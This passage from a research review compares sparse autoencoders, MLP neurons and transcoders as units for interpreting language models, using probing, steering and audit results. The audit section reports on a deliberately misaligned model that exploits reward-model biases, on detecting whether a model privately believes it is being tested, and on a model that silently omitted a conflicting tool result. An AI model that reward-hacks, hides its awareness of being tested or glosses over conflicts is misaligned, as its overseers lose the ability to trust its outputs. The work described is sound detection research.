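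These vectors come from optimisation, and Makelov and colleagues showed that training for an effect can find pathways that a model doesn't normally use. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has given a good reason to regard SAE directions as more natural. His result is a strong reason for caution in interpreting interventions, but it doesn't show how often one direction has several uses in natural activations.

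### The MLP as a ready-made dictionary

Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, those of an MLP's hidden layer are not arbitrary, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A neuron also has the same parts as a latent. Its input weights determine when it is active, and it adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. An MLP is therefore already a dictionary for its own output, which it reconstructs perfectly without extra training.

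Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran SAEBench on this ready-made dictionary. They compared it with SAEs trained on the MLP's output and with transcoders. A transcoder is a dictionary fitted to a computation. It receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output through a wide, sparse layer of latents:

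MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, with z = ReLU(Wx + a)

Each latent then describes a step ("when the input looks like this, add that") rather than just part of an activation. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, including those for a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons on each token and for a control with random weights.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random network |
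|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| SCR | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer very limited advantages over neurons, but the results for the random network complicate this conclusion. On auto-interpretability, the SAE scores 0.07 higher than the neurons, while the neurons score only 0.03 higher than the random network. In Llama-3.1-8B these gaps are 0.07 and 0.10, so the neurons differ more clearly from the random network there. The SAE's lead on SCR is large, but Chanin's audit found that measure unreliable. Low absorption also means little, because a random network scores close to zero too.

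Weak activations seem to make neurons hard to describe. Discarding all but the ten strongest brings the neurons' description score almost level with the SAE's, but those ten neurons reproduce only 16% of the variance in the MLP's output.

One author also judged 50 units of each kind from their ten strongest passages, without knowing which kind each unit was, and found a pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten version, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. Neurons and SAE latents scored about the same mainly because both did poorly, with about 70% of each uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues' rater, by contrast, found most latents easy to interpret. The difference may come from the model, the SAE or the rater, and we can't tell which with only one rater per study.

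The methods can find different things despite their similar scores. When Ye and colleagues compared output directions, 66% of the transcoder's latents had no neuron with a cosine above 0.3, and only 3% had one above 0.9. They suggest that the transcoder either broke neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the MLP doesn't have. A latent below the 0.3 threshold could also summarise a real group of neurons. For example, a latent that combined 12 neurons equally would have a cosine of only 0.29 with each of them if their output vectors were at right angles.

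Neurons and latents can also be compared by how many of each a circuit needs. For choosing singular or plural verbs, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover only half of a small model's performance, far more than the number of latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about 100 neurons are enough to control this behaviour, and that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. They selected neurons with a gradient-based method they developed, so the earlier figure may partly reflect poor selection.

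### The claim that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including the 2023 OpenAI study that found few well-explained neurons in GPT-2 and a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination. He also reports that ordinary improvements to the same model's architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in its size or training data.

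For language models, he gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He explains most apparent mixtures as an original job that expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

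This account is plausible, but almost any two uses of a neuron can seem related to someone looking for a connection. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more controlled tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

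- **Sparsity**: setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.
- **Jobs**: the team traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Descriptions**: AI agents wrote descriptions that let a judge predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.
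- **Simulation**: activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This applies to the range where it fires strongly.

The simulation result is the most impressive because it tests whether a description captures what the model depends on in the neuron's activity. The 95% figure is weaker evidence because random text is easy to reject, and random directions in BERT had seemed as easy to interpret as neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but their main scores for descriptions don't show how well a random direction would do.

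Both works come from Goodfire, a company with interpretability products and a commercial interest in the claim that models are easy to read. Goodfire used to offer an interface for steering Llama 3 with SAEs but had retired it by February 2026. The new claims also support this change of direction, which is a reason to want independent replications.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched in Goodfire's own test model, and counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Sparsity in this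 sense is real, but explaining one prediction in terms of neurons could still involve hundreds of thousands of them.

Another objection is that the descriptions may not hold on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Explanations would be most useful in these cases, and descriptions of neurons have failed to transfer between datasets before.

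### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, though it would look polysemantic to someone who read only the prompts. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

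This doesn't contradict the low ratings neurons received in 2023, because those ratings depended mostly on the text that activates a neuron. A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs, and what it adds can still have a single readable meaning.

The 1% figure is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because a random vector would probably seldom add even one readable concept, let alone two. Comparing how often neurons and random directions add exactly one concept is more informative. The result also depends on the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate output vectors into concepts. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions can corrupt this average. If the lens misses a neuron's second concept, the 1% figure will be too low.

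### What would decide between them

The old and new studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. Bricken and colleagues rated a one-layer model across the whole range of activations and judged mostly by the input. The 2026 studies examine much larger models, concentrate on strong activations, consider the output and use AI agents as readers. Applying the new tools to the one-layer model and the old rubric to a newer model would show which of these changes made neurons look readable.

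A fair test would also apply the same blinded procedure to neurons, SAE latents and transcoder latents from the same layer, and to random rotations of the neurons. A rotation preserves all the information in the hidden layer but replaces the neuron axes with arbitrary ones. If researchers have read too much into the evidence for superposition, neurons should do far better than their rotated versions, and learned latents should add little. If neurons barely beat the rotations while latents do well, the older view that superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret is right.

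Two more tests could help show whether neurons combine things arbitrarily. In the first, a judge would see a neuron's main use and pick its second use from five candidates, one of them real. The judge should be right 20% of the time if the combinations are arbitrary, and much more often if neurons take on related uses. In the second, researchers would train a model twice from different seeds. If many ways of packing things into neurons are almost equally good, different things should share a neuron in each run. Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two small transformers favoured latents over neurons, but a similar comparison between two modern models would be much stronger evidence.

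Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP, because overlap in both places would cause too much interference. On that view, neurons could be the right units for what an MLP computes, but reading the residual stream would still require something like an SAE.

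## Practical use as evidence

If SAEs find the units a model works with, they should help people monitor or control that model. This argument appeals to researchers because success on a practical task doesn't depend on how anyone defines a feature. But either of its two premises could be false.

A latent's usefulness for a task does not show that it is part of the model's own computation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that distinguishes ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The latent fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended in a full stop and human text in a space. This difference would make the latent useful for the task even if the model did nothing with it.

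The other premise, that real features must help, does not always hold. The animal-drawing network works with fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Detecting animals that make bad pets might require combining thirty of them, so a classifier limited to five latents would do badly even with a perfect dictionary. More generally, an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. They can help only by making the right rule easier to learn, for instance when there are few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage of this kind.

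### Probing with strong baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they compared sparse probes that used 16 or 128 latents in Gemma-2-9B with baselines that used the raw activation, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that does best on the test data by luck. The team therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner would, and compared the test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. Under ordinary conditions, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

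The team then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same sentences, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. It may still be a real feature for the English words, but its description, "mentions of living rooms", is too broad.

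An earlier Anthropic study of a single dataset found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines in that comparison used only the last token. When the baselines also used the whole prompt, through learned attention weights, the share fell to 8.7%.

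Defenders of SAEs object that the main experiments used one fixed layer, which the team chose because the baselines did best there. Suppose the model represents a concept with one feature at layer 12 but only as a mixture of thirty features at layer 20. A probe on the raw activation at layer 20 can use all thirty, while a probe on 16 latents cannot. A fairer test would use the validation data to choose a layer for each method. The objection is reasonable, but it applies less to the probes with 128 latents, which have room for such mixtures.

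### Detecting harmful requests

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task that matters for safety. They trained probes on requests that included some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and tested the probes on new datasets with different jailbreaks. The test data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. They expected probes on a few latents to pick up only the essential signs of harmful intent, and so to transfer better to the new data.

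A linear probe on the raw activation generalized better than probes on SAE latents, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case a perfect dictionary wouldn't contain one either, and the linear probe succeeds by adding up many other concepts. Or the SAE may have failed to learn features that the model does have. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction. Its AUC was only 0.001 lower than that of a probe on the raw activation on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. This probe could draw on every latent, so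 the limit on the number of latents can't explain the loss, and the SAE must have discarded some relevant information.

The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They don't consider any one negative result decisive, but besides their own they cite failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The successes with clear baselines mostly involve narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, is also negative about current SAEs but says future ones might be more useful.

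### Steering with latents and with simpler directions

Steering with dictionary features competes with other methods, including prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The steered model answers an ordinary instruction, and a language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an otherwise perfect answer that omits the concept scores 0.

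Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. This ranking is weak evidence about whether latents are real, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison with difference in means is more informative. This method subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, then steers along the resulting direction. Difference in means also beat SAEs, although it needs labelled examples.

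However, AxBench took its concepts from published descriptions of the latents, so a latent with a bad description would fail even if it steered well. Those descriptions mostly reflect the text that activates a latent, and Liu and colleagues found that this often differs from what the latent promotes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents whose firing predicted a tag such as "baseball", removed those with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On Gemma-2-9B, for several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

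Part of the improvement came from the simpler concepts, since prompting scored higher with them too. But on the rating for including the concept, the latents scored nearly as high as prompting, which they had not done with their published descriptions. Skipping the check on a latent's effect made only a modest difference. For these well-matched latents, firing on posts about a topic was a good guide to whether a latent could make the model write about it. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, the result doesn't show how a typical latent behaves.

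*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score is the harmonic mean of how often answers are in the right language and how relevant they are. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, raw activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
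| Prompting in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting in the target language | 67.3 |
| Directions from linear probes | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, SAE latents | 42.3 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the 42-point gap to the SAE's latents. SAEs were available for only five layers, and the two difference-in-means methods had their best settings at different layers, 25 for the SAE and 20 for the raw activations.

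The formula for the SAE method gives a stronger reason for caution. Let Δ be the difference between the average latent values in the target language and in the source language. The method changes the activation h to

h + α DΔ / ‖Δ‖

Here α is the steering strength and the columns of D are the latents' directions. DΔ is the difference between the average reconstructions in the two languages. If the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, this would equal the difference between the average activations, and both methods would push h in the same direction. At a given layer, the gap can therefore come only from reconstruction error and the size of the push. A dictionary of meaningless directions that reconstructed perfectly would do as well as the true features, so the score provides almost no evidence about individual latents.

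*CLaS-Bench* suggests two possible causes, reconstruction error and SAE training data that covers some languages poorly. The SAE method scored 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese, where raw activations scored 84.6. The paper also cites earlier work that switched a model's language with a single latent in up to 90% of cases.

Linear probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, but steering with their directions worked poorly. A direction that is good for detecting something can be poor for controlling it, whether or not it comes from an SAE, so a latent that fails at one of these tasks may still succeed at the other.

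### Do more readable dictionaries steer better?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) compares the interpretability and steering performance of 90 SAEs, trained on three models with five designs and six sparsity levels. Each SAE was ranked by its average auto-interpretability score and by its average steering score on AxBench's scale. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

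The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520 it was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, that could be chance. The team then steered only with latents that greatly changed the model's confidence about the next token when amplified. This raised steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with readability disappeared.

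Some correlation between the auto-interpretability and steering scores was likely, because an inaccurate description of a latent lowers both. The steering test checks whether the output contains the concept in that description. But noise in the ratings weakens any correlation. Because the study compares averages for whole dictionaries, it also doesn't show whether the readable latents within one dictionary steer better than the unreadable ones. It does show that researchers can't choose an SAE for steering by its auto-interpretability score alone.

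### Finding things nobody asked about

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe in that situation. They think SAEs are easier to justify when a reusable set of latents helps people discover something new.

One such use is generating hypotheses about labelled text, which Smith and colleagues list among the "signs of life" for SAEs. For example, a newspaper that wants to know why some headlines attract more readers can run its headlines through a model and an SAE, find the latents that differ most between popular and unpopular headlines, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "questions attract more readers", which the newspaper can test on new headlines without the SAE.

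Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their own data by looking at SAE latents. One of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful requests seemed to fire on question marks, and they realised that only the harmless requests included questions. They cleaned up differences like this before the main experiment, which probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed.

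Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, a classifier based on this one latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activation, perhaps because it had less capacity to learn the errors. But logistic regression could also reveal the bad labels and the punctuation shortcut in the ChatGPT data. SAEs are mainly more convenient here, because they split the data into separate patterns that often already have descriptions.

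These discoveries are about the text. Smith and colleagues point out that one could even use an SAE for Gemma to find problems in data intended for a different model. A hypothesis about headlines can be right even if no model uses the latent that led to it, so success at this task is weak evidence that the latent is a feature of the model.

### Auditing models before release

An audit is a more relevant test, because it looks for something in the model itself. Anthropic's recent audits have used a rival to SAEs that replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method in May.

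1. A copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both so that the vector comes closer to the original activation.

Both copies first learn from summaries of text written by Claude, which gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the team checked them in other ways.

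- **Hidden codes**: paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the verbaliser was probably not hiding much information in its choice of words.
- **Interventions**: when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, and the rhyme changed as intended about half of the time.
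- **Training data**: an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker before any plausible clue had appeared. The team later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.
- **Suspicion of being tested**: the descriptions mentioned a test more often when the team steered the model towards that belief, and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic.

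In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team also checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates the causal effect of SAE latents on an output. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91" that was active before the tool call had a larger effect on the answer than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. This is better evidence that the model uses these latents than a readable description would be, but it covers only one answer and the effects are estimates.

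The descriptions often get details wrong, such as naming a historical source that the text doesn't mention, though their general themes are more reliable. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It takes far more compute to run than an SAE because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. It had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover that the model had learned that these were documented biases. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do so without access to the training data. Adding an SAE did not reliably help. Agents found SAE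 latents for individual biases, such as the chocolate one, but not for the idea that connected them.

The comparison favoured the natural language autoencoder, because both of its halves started as copies of the misaligned model, which had been trained on documents about the biases, while the SAE was trained only on activations from generic text. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data. The SAE's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a feature for reward-model bias. The chocolate latent may be real without being the one an auditor needs.

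Since 2025, laboratories have described a narrower role for SAEs than many researchers had hoped. Google DeepMind's team kept them for debugging data and exploring unexplained behaviour. Anthropic still develops them, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* include work on turn-averaged SAEs, which summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use natural language autoencoders in future audits to detect whether a model represents a situation as a test without stating this in its output.
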